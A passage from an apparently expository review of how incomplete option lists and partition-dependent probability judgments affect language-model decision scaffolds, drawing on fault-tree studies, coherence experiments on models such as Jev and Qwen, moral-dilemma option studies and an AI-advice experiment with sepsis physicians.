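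The experiment doesn't show that a model can write a good list. Claude wrote the simulated world, with a list of situations designed to be sufficient, and Vatsa and Eiers acknowledge that it doesn't test "how well one can be posed". Even so, a richer description helped. The table included only what the agent could observe, and a solver that also tracked probabilities for the hidden facts needed 27.9 minutes, 2 minutes less. That saving is nearly as large as the algorithm's advantage over the model's reasoned choices.

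Rough probability estimates can be good enough, because an error in one matters only if it changes which option is best. Vatsa and Eiers illustrate this with failed software tests at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. A failure may come from a real fault in new code or may be intermittent. Dismissing a real fault loses two hours of a developer's time, undoing a sound change loses one, and passing the failure to a person takes a quarter of an hour either way. If b is the probability of a real fault, the expected losses in hours are 2b for dismissing the failure, 1 − b for undoing the change and 0.25 for passing it on. Passing it on loses the least time whenever b is between 0.125 and 0.75, so an estimate of 0.3 leads to the same choice as the true value of 0.5.

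A missing option can make an otherwise harmless error in a probability harmful. Suppose nobody had listed passing the failure on. The choice between the other two options changes at b = 1/3, and the same error now puts the estimate on the wrong side of that threshold. An agent that estimated 0.3 would dismiss the failure, with a true expected loss of 1 hour, compared with 0.5 for undoing the change and 0.25 for passing the failure on.

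### The guide and the return to the model

Vatsa and Eiers protect against an incomplete table in two ways. First, they take the checks from the written troubleshooting guide instead of from past cases. None of the 1,013 picture-messaging tasks used for training had a fault in the phone's VPN (a private network connection), so the estimated probability of such a fault was zero. A state with zero probability has no effect on a one-off expected-utility calculation, but here the controller still checks the VPN last if the customer keeps reporting that messages won't send.

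This worked well on faults missing from the training data. Qwen solved 22 of 60 such tasks alone and 42 with the first controller. On 60 others, tried three times each, a later controller raised Qwen's share of successful attempts from 67.2% to 97.8%.

But the guide probably already covered these faults, because Barres and colleagues had language models write it from the benchmark's tasks and their solutions, then refined it by hand. A real company's guide may be older than the customer's phone and so may not cover its faults. The tests therefore show that the controller can handle a fault with no past cases, but they don't show whether it can handle one that the guide's writers didn't anticipate.

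The second protection is to return unfamiliar situations to the model, along with the whole conversation. This was rarely necessary. The 1,721 training conversations produced 69 distinct situations, and the last 179 of these conversations added none. When Vatsa and Eiers replayed 965 test conversations in which a model had worked alone, they found unfamiliar situations on only 5 of 17,438 turns.

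These figures are less reassuring than they look, because a situation counts as unfamiliar only when facts already on the list appear in a new combination. A new type of fault doesn't create an unfamiliar situation, since the situation records which checks remain, not which fault is present. If the rules left out travel, a customer abroad would appear to be in a familiar situation and the controller would carry on as usual. A cruder list would look even more complete, and a list with no facts would have only one situation, so the controller would never encounter a new one.

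Vatsa and Eiers anticipate this objection and reply that the controller solves most tasks without any model, so the facts it uses must be enough to decide well. Its success is good evidence because it depends on whether the phones worked, which the list can't determine. They also recommend splitting a situation when the conversations grouped under it keep needing different options. Both methods require many similar cases with known results.

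Returning to the model can also produce new options, which the solver can't generate. If the model repeatedly handles a situation in a new way that works, developers can add that option to the next version of the table.

### Decisions without a guide

Vatsa and Eiers call a decision optimal if it is "optimal for the states we chose", and they leave the best choice of states as an open problem. An AI coding agent wrote the controllers under their direction, using the guide, the tools and the logs. Testing exposed mistakes to fix in the next version, and failures fell from 20 to 12 to 5 per 114 tasks. This suggests that a model can help build a good frame when it has a guide and plenty of feedback. Vatsa and Eiers haven't tested a controller that a coding agent built alone from their written recipe.

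A farmer choosing an orchard doesn't have a guide to everything that could go wrong, or a thousand earlier cases of the same decision. If the choice isn't working, no one will tell the farmer in time to try another. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) points out that a situation has unlimited valid descriptions, and that the goal determines which are useful. Its agent describes how the world should look after its next action, then checks whether it does. This check can reveal that an action failed, but not that the agent overlooked an option.

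Results outside phone support also varied with the kind of work. In a stock-ordering test, where the only decision is how much to order, the solved policy scored 0.625, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. When the agent fixed bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, the situation determined what to do on only 15 to 22% of its turns, compared with 98% of Opus's turns in phone support. Most of the work was writing new code, and the controller didn't significantly increase the number of bugs fixed.

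Many agent benchmarks avoid having to list options by taking them from a simulated environment. ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, can give the agent every action it may take at each step. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, found that this list reveals much of the answer, because an action such as taking a bowl from a cabinet appears only if the bowl is there. A script that read only the list and searched places in a fixed order solved all 134 games in the test.

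In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on ALFWorld with and without the list. Before further training, it succeeded in 11.48% of attempts with the list and 0.02% without it. After training to predict what it would observe next, it succeeded in 37.30% with the list and 8.95% without it. Failing to think of options explains only part of this gap. Before the further training, 98% of the model's steps without the list led to no action, and these failures included badly worded commands as well as actions that were impossible at the time.

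A complete list of options doesn't guarantee a good choice either. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* also gives systems a complete list, and the six most accurate systems made 73 to 85% of their errors after correctly answering every factual question about the situation. On ALFWorld, telling one of these systems its next subgoal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it more facts raised it by at most 5.

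## Splitting and merging outcomes: effects on a model's probabilities

The phone-support solver could estimate its probabilities from more than a thousand past conversations. For a one-off decision, a scaffold has to ask a model for the probabilities, and the model's answers may depend on how the list divides the outcomes. Partition invariance makes coarse and fine tables agree only if the probability of a lumped outcome equals the sum of its parts' probabilities. People often violate this condition, and so do some models, though not always in the same direction.

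### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, published by the same researchers in 1978, on what happens when some causes are missing from the tree. Three groups of students each looked at a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each cause accounted for. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The other two groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told every group that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

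Students who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" a share of 0.078. One of the shorter trees left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, which had a combined share of 0.39 on the full tree. The share for "all other problems" should therefore have risen to 0.468, but it only doubled. About a fifth of the missing probability went to "all other problems", and the rest went to the three other remaining branches. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start.

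*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the error. People may not think of the unlisted causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The evidence supported the first two but not the third. That fits the original experiment, where telling people the list was incomplete didn't stop the error.

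Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support s(A), and the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "the server fails" has support 3 and "the server keeps working" has support 7. The judged probability of failure is then 3/10, or 0.3. If describing the failure as "the server has a repairable failure or loses its data" brings more to mind and raises its support to 4, the judged probability of the same event becomes 4/11, or 0.36. Brenner and Koehler call this effect unpacking, in which a description that lists an event's components gets more support than one that leaves them implicit. In the theory, the probabilities of an event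 and its complement still add up to one, but the separately judged probabilities of three or more exclusive events can add up to more than one.

Even people don't always follow this pattern. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the probabilities people assigned to two complementary events added up to more than one in some cases and less than one in others.

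A third finding is that people's probabilities depend on how many events are listed. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that these probabilities lean towards an equal share for each event. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little, and they call the result partition dependence. The wording of a question alone can suggest a number of categories. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier study by Fox and Rottenstreich, gives the example of next week's weather. Someone asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day may start from one half (hottest or not), whereas someone thinking about which day will be hottest may start from one seventh.

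Decision analysts commonly specify a set of exclusive and exhaustive events before asking for probabilities, and so do scaffolds like DeLLMa. If a model has the same bias, whoever writes the list also partly sets the probabilities.

### Three labels, asked about separately

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. They mainly studied Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and compared it with the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B.

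They used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the label indicates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other 60, the label is the answer that a medical abstract supports (yes, no or maybe). The models answered ten questions per item, each in a separate request: whether each label applied, whether each did not, whether one of the other two did, and which of the three was correct. This kind of test needs no answer key, because probability theory determines how the ten answers should relate.

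Li and colleagues obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways. They measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" rather than "no", and in a separate run they asked it to write down a probability for each answer.

| Measure | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three single-label probabilities | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 | about 1.03 |
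| Average gap between 1 and P(A) + P(not A) | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| P(A or B) minus the sum of P(A) and P(B) | 0 | −0.137 | −0.041 | not asked |
| P(A or B) minus P(not C) | 0 | −0.050 | −0.063 | not asked |

Jev's three probabilities added up to more than one on 159 of the 160 items, as support theory predicts for people. Qwen's first-word probabilities added up to less than one on 132 items. Neither model showed the unpacking effect, in which naming the outcomes that make up an event raises its judged probability. "A or B" and "not C" describe the same event here, but both models gave "A or B" a lower probability.

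The two Qwen columns come from the same model, so part of the incoherence comes from the method used to read off the probability. With the first-word method, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote its probabilities down, it tended toward the opposite error, answering "yes" to both in 47 pairs. A developer who lowered the first-word probabilities to correct for a human-style excess would therefore make them worse.

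An older theory of human judgment gives a fairly good description of Jev's average errors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found human-like deviations in four models of that time, and explained them with the Bayesian Sampler. In this theory, a judge mentally samples N cases, counts how often the event occurs, and adds β imaginary cases on each side. The expected answer for an event with probability p is

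(N·p + β) / (N + 2β),

which pulls every answer towards one half. With N = 10 and β = 2, an event with probability 1/3 gets 0.381. Jev's average for a single label was 0.380. The formula gives 0.619 for a two-label statement, and Jev's average was 0.624. Splitting an event into more questions adds another pull each time, so the sum grows with the number of parts.

The formula doesn't fully fit Jev's probabilities. It implies that P(A) and P(not A) add up to one on average, but Jev's added up to 1.054. Jev's pull was also concentrated on items where it was uncertain, and almost disappeared where it was confident.

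The sample is small, and each kind of question has only one wording, so the results don't show how much the answers would change if a question were reworded without changing its meaning. Li and colleagues also ran Qwen without letting it reason first.

### Merging two answers to a question about an image

The error can be large enough to change a model's answer. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) studied the d3 models, which answer multiple-choice questions about images by giving each option a probability. When asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, the smallest model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave it only 0.31 and chose "center" instead.

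Noh and colleagues merged options in this way 3,427 times. On average, a merged option's probability was 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of its members' probabilities. In 31% of cases it was at least five points lower than the probability of its most probable member, which coherent probabilities don't allow. An average of the members' strengths predicted the merged option better than their sum did. The shortfall persisted in larger models. It was 8.7 points with 8.4 billion parameters and 5.4 points with 26 billion.

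The main measure, the partition violation, compares the model's probabilities for the regrouped question with those found by adding up its answers to the original question. The violation is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the guitar it was at least 0.98 − 0.31 = 0.67, or 67 points. The smallest model averaged 14.8 points over all merged and regrouped questions.

Ordinary training on correct answers raised the model's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6% but also raised the violation to 19.3 points. The model became more confident about each question separately, and nothing in the training connected a merged option to the options it combines.

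Noh and colleagues' own method, CORE, does make that connection. It mixes the untrained model's probabilities for the original options with the correct answer, in proportions of 0.7 to 0.3. Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A is correct. The mixture is about 0.64, 0.215 and 0.145. CORE then trains the model towards this same mixture on versions of the question in which the options are reordered, merged or split into groups, or one option is added or dropped. The target for "A or B" is thus 0.855, whatever probability the untrained model would have given that merged option.

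This reduced the violation to 5.8 points and raised accuracy to 67.1%. The best competing method reduced the violation to 9.4 points when trained on the same regrouped questions, so the questions account for much of the improvement. The model's average confidence in its top answer barely changed, so CORE didn't succeed by making the model less confident. The improvement also carried over to merged options worded with "either" or "one of", though less well to those written with a slash.

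Every merged option named the options it combined. Noh and colleagues leave broader descriptions, such as "left half", to later work. Decision tables mostly use broad descriptions, such as "failure" with no mention of data loss.

The most capable models may be considerably more coherent. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 violated rules of probability in 18.8% of judgments and people in 58.5%. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different kinds of judgment or decision about the same case. For the strongest models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted most of the answers well, and differences in framing mattered much less than for weaker models. But the unknown always had two possible values, so the experiment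 didn't test the effect of splitting one of them into three.

### How a split changes the choice

Suppose an option leads to a good outcome worth 100 with weight 0.7, or a bad outcome worth 0 with weight 0.3. Its expected utility is 70. If someone lists the bad outcome as three variants, each also worth 0, and the model gives each variant the full 0.3, the weights add up to 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.6. Normalising gives the bad variants a combined share of 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.5625 and lowers the expected utility to 43.75. If the alternative is a guaranteed 60, the split changes the decision without adding any information about the world.

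This case is extreme because the model ignores the split completely, but smaller biases can have the same effect. The table below adds two of them, assuming that the variants are equally likely and that their true probabilities add up to 0.3. In the third column, every probability moves a quarter of the way towards an equal share, as in partition dependence. In the last column, the model judges each outcome separately with the Bayesian Sampler values that roughly match Jev's averages (N = 10, β = 2), and code normalises the results.

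| Number of bad variants | Each keeps the full weight of 0.3 | Pull towards equal shares | Separate questions, pull towards one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 65 | 64.3 |
| 2 | 53.8 | 60.8 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 43.75 | 58.75 | 50 |

The correct answer is 70 throughout. With three variants, all three biases make the guaranteed 60 look better. Splitting the good outcome would have the opposite effect. DeLLMa's verbal ratings have the same problem.

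Normalising hides the error. Weights that add up to 1.6 are obviously wrong, but once normalised they add up to one and look fine, so a scaffold should record the sum before it normalises. Asking one question about all the outcomes makes their probabilities add up to one but doesn't guarantee that each probability is right. When Jev was asked which label applied, its probabilities always added up to one, but they differed from its rescaled yes-or-no probabilities by 0.096 on average. Jhang found that generating the probabilities of three exhaustive options together and then normalising them reduced the error in the normalised values, but could not confirm any gain in accuracy.

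### What training for coherence can repair

CORE trains a model to give matching probabilities to different groupings. Yamin and colleagues trained models to keep the same probability when the stakes change, and to act on it. They first asked each model five times for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, without mentioning a decision. They averaged the answers, then presented the same facts with a decision, using five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them.

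Mentioning the stakes changed the models' probabilities, although it gave no new evidence about the event. With short answers, the untrained models' probabilities shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain. Training reduced this to between 0.02 and 0.12. The researchers trained each model to give its own earlier average and the action that followed from it, so it learned to be consistent with itself. They never told it whether the student had actually dropped out.

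The trained models had more trouble keeping their probabilities stable in new subject areas, and more trouble choosing the right action when the costs were stated in unfamiliar ways. When the researchers left a whole class of descriptions out of training, the models trained on short answers still chose an action that contradicted their own probability in 16 to 43% of decisions.

Training also taught the models to decline to decide when a cost was withheld. But a single model trained both to spot missing costs and to choose an action still chose wrongly in 12 to 27% of the cases that stated both costs. The researchers therefore split the work between two trained models. One checked whether both costs were present and passed complete cases to the other, which made the decision. This pair did best for five of the six base models, handling 88 to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish.

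These repairs are useful. Zhu and Griffiths cite a theorem that for any incoherent set of probabilities, at least one coherent set is closer to the true frequencies. But the theorem doesn't identify which one, and it only covers events that someone has asked about. A model that gave every label in Li and colleagues' test a probability of 1/3, and every pair of labels 2/3, would pass all the checks even if it ignored the item's content.

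A model's probabilities can be coherent even when its list omits a possible outcome. Let L be the set of listed states, and suppose their true probabilities add up to P(L), which is less than one. A model that considers only these states may give each state s the probability P(s) / P(L). These probabilities add up to one, a merged state gets the sum of its parts' probabilities, and the probabilities of any statement and its negation add up to one. They are coherent because they are the correct probabilities assuming that nothing outside the list will happen.

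The server table without data loss was an example. CORE's training does the same when it drops an option from a question, because its target scales up the probabilities of the others. This scaling is reasonable in a multiple-choice test, where the model has to pick one of the options shown. In a real decision, it would teach the model to spread the probability of an omitted outcome over the listed ones. Yamin and colleagues' training would then keep those probabilities stable, however the stakes were described.

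### Adding a state for "something else"

A catch-all state can reserve some probability for forgotten outcomes, but that probability may be too low. In the fault-tree experiment, participants gave "all other problems" about a third of the probability it should have had. A model that made the same mistake and gave the catch-all 0.05 should have given it about 0.15.

Jev and Qwen erred very differently, so other models may not make the same mistakes. Developers can repeat the fault-tree experiment on their own model. They ask for probabilities on a list that includes data loss, then remove that state and ask again. If data loss had a probability of 0.1, the probability of "something else" should rise by 0.1. If it hardly changes, the model is treating "something else" as one more item on the list, regardless of what it has to cover. This test works only with known outcomes, but it shows whether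 the probability of "something else" responds to omissions at all.

The value of the catch-all is harder to get right. If the agent gives "something else" the same value under every option, whether 0 or −1,000, the ranking cannot change, because every option gains or loses the same amount. If the agent gives it each option's average over the listed states, every expected utility stays the same. Both are natural choices when the agent has no idea what value to enter, and both make the catch-all useless. The catch-all affects the choice only if the unlisted outcomes are worse for some options than for others, and the agent has to say how much worse.

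In the first server table, the lead was 10 points, so a catch-all with probability 0.05 required a difference of 190. In general, if the best option leads by D on the listed states and the catch-all has probability c, the difference must exceed D(1 − c)/c.

| Probability of "something else" | Difference needed to change the choice |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 990 |
| 0.05 | 190 |
| 0.10 | 90 |
| 0.15 | 57 |
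| 0.20 | 40 |

The result depends heavily on the catch-all's probability, which is the least reliable number in the calculation. Tripling it from 0.05 to 0.15, as the fault-tree results would suggest for a person, cuts the required difference from 190 to 57. Even a probability of 0.04 would change the choice if everything in the catch-all were as bad as data loss, which made a difference of 260. A catch-all is therefore best used to flag close decisions for a person to review, not to decide them by itself.

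### Running the calculation at several grains

The other check is to calculate the expected utilities with a coarse list of outcomes, then with finer ones, and see whether the same option wins. This requires only a few more calls to the model and no answer key. It would catch the example above, where the option scores 70 with one bad outcome and 43.75 with three. It would probably catch real errors too. Noh and colleagues compared the probability of each merged option with the sum from the original question. The two fell on opposite sides of 0.5 in 18.6% of cases before training and 7.4% after training with CORE.

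When splitting an outcome changes which option wins, the finer list may still be wrong, so the agent should first add up the probabilities of the variants. If the bad outcome had 0.3 on the coarse list and its variants add up to 0.5625, the split has distorted the probabilities. If they still add up to 0.3, the values must have changed because the finer list includes something the coarse one missed, as it did in the server example, where a failure could destroy data.

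When the probabilities are wrong, the agent can ask the model first for the total probability of a bad outcome, say 0.3, and then for how to divide it among the variants. The total then stays the same however many variants are listed. The model may still divide the 0.3 too evenly, which does no harm if the variants have similar values but can matter a lot if one of them is a disaster. The first question also depends on a choice about how finely to divide outcomes, since somebody chose "good" and "bad" as the top two categories.

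*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* suggests another correction. It models a judgment as a combination of the real support for an event and a fixed pull towards treating all events as equally likely. If two judgments contain the same pull, subtracting one from the other removes it. With the Bayesian Sampler values used above, a good outcome of probability 0.7 gets 0.643, one bad variant of probability 0.1 gets 0.214, and "either of these" gets 0.714. Subtracting the variant's 0.214 from 0.714 gives 0.5 for the good outcome, and subtracting the good outcome's 0.643 gives 0.071 for the variant, which restores the correct ratio of seven to one.

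This correction would fail on the d3 models. They often gave a merged option less probability than one of its members, so some of the differences would be negative. A developer would have to find out how a particular model errs before choosing a correction.

If the same option wins however finely the outcomes are divided, the user can be more confident that the division did not determine the result. But every list may omit the same outcome. For example, splitting "no failure" and "repairable failure" into ten finer states still leaves out data loss. The check is more useful if the model has to produce the finer list itself, because it may include data loss when asked to name the different ways a server can fail.

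## Adding options to the list: moral dilemmas and sepsis treatment

Adding an option to an expected-utility calculation doesn't change how the old options compare, but it may change how people and language models compare them. Two experiments published in 2026 measured reactions to added options, one by adding two options to moral dilemmas and the other by pointing out treatments to doctors. How much people need such help depends on how many good options they think of by themselves.

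### How many good options people list unaided

In one of the Oklahoma experiments, Gettys and his colleagues asked students to suggest ways to relieve the campus parking shortage. The students had unlimited time and could write down any idea. Raters scored the pooled suggestions on a scale where the best one got 100 points. The typical student listed about 11 actions, two or three of which scored above 45. The pooled list had 25 actions above that score. Two thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was covering heavily at the time. Only 7% suggested the highest-scoring action, improving local public transport.

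Students who could earn up to a dollar for each good action did about as well as students without a bonus, and those paid for quantity did slightly better. After a week's break, students mostly came up with minor variations on their earlier ideas. They also didn't know how many good actions they had missed, and typically guessed about three when asked. Gettys thought the same failure of memory caused both problems, because people can't count an option as missing if they can't recall it. A reviewer's feeling that a list is complete is therefore weak evidence that it is.

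A pooled list is a demanding standard because a single person will almost always fall short of it, but a few people come close. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 undergraduates and 12 graduate students in psychology how a penniless Canadian student who was not allowed to work could live in Oklahoma. The graduate students suggested 213 actions in all and the undergraduates 127, and the best graduate student nearly matched the pooled list. The graduate students also had a much higher median score (56 versus 30) on a test of divergent thinking, which asks for as many uses as possible for common objects.

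The same graduate students had done about equally well on a problem they knew from experience, how to attract good students to their own department, so familiarity with the subject seems to have mattered less than divergent thinking. But the study had no experts of ordinary ability to compare them with, and Engelmann and Gettys leave open how much expertise helps.

### Compromises and reframed options in moral dilemmas

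Experiments on moral dilemmas usually offer two options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two more options to each of 307 dilemmas. They based 156 of the dilemmas on film plots and adapted the other 151 from a collection of risky situations that AI systems might face.

One new option was a compromise, which had to preserve at least one main aim of each original option and include a concrete rule for trading off those aims. The other was a reframed option, which had to change the conflict by introducing a new moral principle, a person or group that the dilemma had left out, or a different time scale or institution. In the server example, backing up the old machine and keeping it running resembles a compromise. Moving the customer data to a rented server would be closer to reframing, because the old machine's failure would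 matter much less.

People with graduate training wrote both new options for 164 dilemmas, under supervision so that they couldn't use AI. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones. Five people and 15 language models then chose among the four options in each dilemma. For each dilemma, the researchers took the people's most common answer and each model's most common answer across five differently worded prompts.

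| Who chose | Compromise by a person (%) | Reframed option by a person (%) | Compromise by GPT-5 (%) | Reframed option by GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 24.5 |
| Average of 15 models | 25.9 | 15.0 | 52.1 | 29.9 |

Random choice would give each option 25%, so people moderately preferred the compromises and chose the reframed options about as often as chance. They picked one of the two new options about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The models picked a new option 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had.

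People and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, so the dilemmas themselves could explain part of this gap. They seem unlikely to explain all of it, because people's choices hardly differed between the two sets. All 15 models showed the gap, which ranged from 14 to 52 percentage points, so it wasn't just GPT-5 favouring its own work. If the preference carries over to decision tables, a model may undervalue an option that a reviewer adds to its list in their own words.

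The prompt also pushed the models towards the new options. Its instructions were to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, which is the purpose of a compromise. In a follow-up test with a neutral prompt, all 12 models chose the new options less often. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, chose them 53.4% of the time, down from 66.1%.

### How the choices changed in value

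Choi and colleagues had another model label each option with the values it represented, such as care or justice. They then compared the options chosen from the two-option version with those chosen from all four. In the film-based dilemmas, the share of wisdom, meaning sound judgment and attention to consequences, rose by 5.8 percentage points for people and by 5.2 to 8.6 points for the seven models the paper reports in detail. The share of freedom fell by 0.8 points for people and by 4.4 to 7.5 points for those models.

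In the AI-facing dilemmas, people's choices shifted away from protection and justice, by 3.9 points each, and towards freedom (4.5 points) and cooperation (4.1 points). The models' choices also shifted towards cooperation, but the share favouring freedom changed much less than it did for people.

Some of this shift must come from the options themselves, because a compromise with an explicit rule is likely to be labeled "wisdom", and nobody could choose it until it was listed. Different people took the two versions, so the results don't show that anyone changed their mind. Still, a developer who infers a model's values from choices between two options is partly measuring what those options happened to represent.

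The one clear exception to the popularity of compromises was the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, where people and models rarely chose either kind of new option. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a preference for decisive action when human safety is at stake. But the category had relatively few dilemmas, and the new options may have been worse there.

### Models that write the new options themselves

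The choice experiment tested whether models would use an option already on the list. In a separate experiment, 13 models wrote a compromise and a reframed option for each of the 164 dilemmas that people had worked on. The researchers evaluated the options written by three of these models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B. Online raters compared the options in pairs, and the table shows how often each writer's option won.

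| Writer | Compromise: overall (%) | Compromise: feasibility (%) | Reframed: overall (%) | Reframed: feasibility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3 | 33.3 | 23.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 33.8 |

All three models clearly beat the human writers overall, though nobody tried to carry out any of the options. The models' advantage was smaller for the feasibility of reframed options, where GPT-5 only matched the human writers and Qwen did worse. Trained evaluators using checklists found a similar pattern. For changing the structure of the conflict, they gave GPT-5's reframed options 90 out of 100 and the human writers' 60. For fitting the constraints of the scenario, the scores were 79.5 and 76.

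The models in these results were told exactly what to produce. One prompt defined a compromise and asked for one, and another did the same for a reframed option. The study therefore supports adding these two requests to a scaffold, but Choi and colleagues did not test whether a model given two options will suggest a third without being asked. Their choice prompt couldn't show this either, because it accepted only a letter from A to D.

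### When a missing option is a real omission

The popularity of a new option doesn't prove that the old list was incomplete. As with the server's backup, a missing option matters only if it was feasible and better than everything listed. The moral dilemmas have no answer key to show whether a new option meets either condition. They are also short texts that GPT-5 wrote or expanded, so they may omit facts that would rule out a compromise. Some real choices are forced, and a list with two options may be accurate if, for example, two patients need the only available operating theatre at once.

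An infeasible option can do more harm than a missing one. If a table gives the backup plan 87.5 points and nobody can make the backup, the calculation will still rank it above everything the company can actually do. But an option doesn't have to be certain to work to deserve a place on the list. Suppose a failed attempt at a backup wastes 5 points' worth of time and leaves the company running the old machine as before, which is then worth 65 instead of 70. If the backup succeeds with probability f, trying it is worth

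87.5f + 65(1 − f),

which exceeds 70 whenever f is above 22%. A compromise that is cheap to try is worth listing even if it will probably fail.

Now suppose that a failed attempt uses up the time the company had to act, leaving it with only 20 points. Trying the backup is then better than "keep running" only if f is above 74%. Many emergencies are like this, which gives people a good reason to avoid compromises in dilemmas about safety. This is also a reason to ask a model how likely each new option is to work and what remains possible if it doesn't.

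### Treatments for doctors to consider or avoid

The second experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), did have an answer key. It studied how 228 critical care physicians in the United States used an AI's advice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, often treated with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) or both. The physicians read descriptions of four to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they chose a plan for the next four hours from a menu of 14 to 16. Five sepsis experts, who didn't see the AI's advice, had rated every plan, and a choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating.

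The AI was a model of patient records, not a language model. It found 100 similar past patients and calculated what share of them had died in hospital after each of 12 treatments. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice:

- the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death
- two or three "Options to Consider" with low estimated risks
- one to three "Options to Avoid" with the highest estimated risks

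Every physician also decided one case without advice. The menu was the same with or without the AI, so the AI's lists only drew attention to some of the treatments already on it. The physicians' choices still changed considerably. The next table shows how often they chose a treatment that the AI had named, or would have named in the unaided cases. Sivaraman and colleagues classed the advice as good or poor according to whether following it would have led to good decisions in that case.

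| Cases | To consider: unaided (%) | To consider: with list (%) | To avoid: unaided (%) | To avoid: with list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.6 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Good advice | 29.7 | 57.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Poor advice | 1.8 | 17.8 | 15.5 | 4.1 |

Unaided physicians almost never chose the poor options, but physicians who saw them listed chose them in more than a sixth of cases. This increase wasn't significantly different from the one for good advice, so there was no clear sign that the physicians could tell good lists from bad ones. Nearly four in five of the physicians had rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis.

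Lists of options to avoid had less effect, largely because physicians seldom chose those treatments anyway. The only significant change was harmful, with the share of physicians choosing a good treatment falling from 15.5% to 4.1% when the AI warned against it.

### Why a single recommendation did better than a list

Listing several options to consider barely changed the quality of physicians' decisions. They chose an optimal plan 47.9% of the time with the list and 47.1% without advice, probably because the effects of good and poor lists roughly cancelled out. With a single recommendation, they chose an optimal plan 56.3% of the time, which was significantly higher than the 42.9% for physicians who saw options to avoid, but not significantly higher than without advice.

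Physicians who always followed the single recommendations would have made an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. The actual physicians did better because they often adapted a poor recommendation, for instance by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the vasopressors by one step. When the single recommendation was poor, they chose such neighbouring plans in 38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% unaided. That increase could be due to chance, but the neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Physicians who saw a list of options showed no similar shift.

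Sivaraman and colleagues expected a list to leave physicians more room to reason for themselves. They now think that comparing the options distracted physicians from the patient, whereas a single surprising recommendation made them look at the case again. The written comments weakly support this. Of the seven physicians who said the advice had made them rethink the case, five had seen a single recommendation.

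The AI's lists also could never include a conditional plan, because all 12 of its treatments were unconditional. The physicians' menu had a few, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor if the patient didn't respond. These have the same form as Savage's plan to have toast in case the omelet is ruined. Still, in one case, a single recommendation close to a conditional plan helped physicians find that plan, and the share who chose it was 24 percentage points higher among those who saw the recommendation.

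### What a human reviewer adds

A developer who plans to have a person approve a model's table before anyone acts on it still has to settle many details of the reviewer's role. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) identified 17 ways of dividing roles between people and language models in 113 papers on decision-making, and found in tests on clinical cases that the choice among them can affect both the model's output and the decision. When the model lists options, one of the most important details is whether the reviewer sees the list before thinking about the problem.

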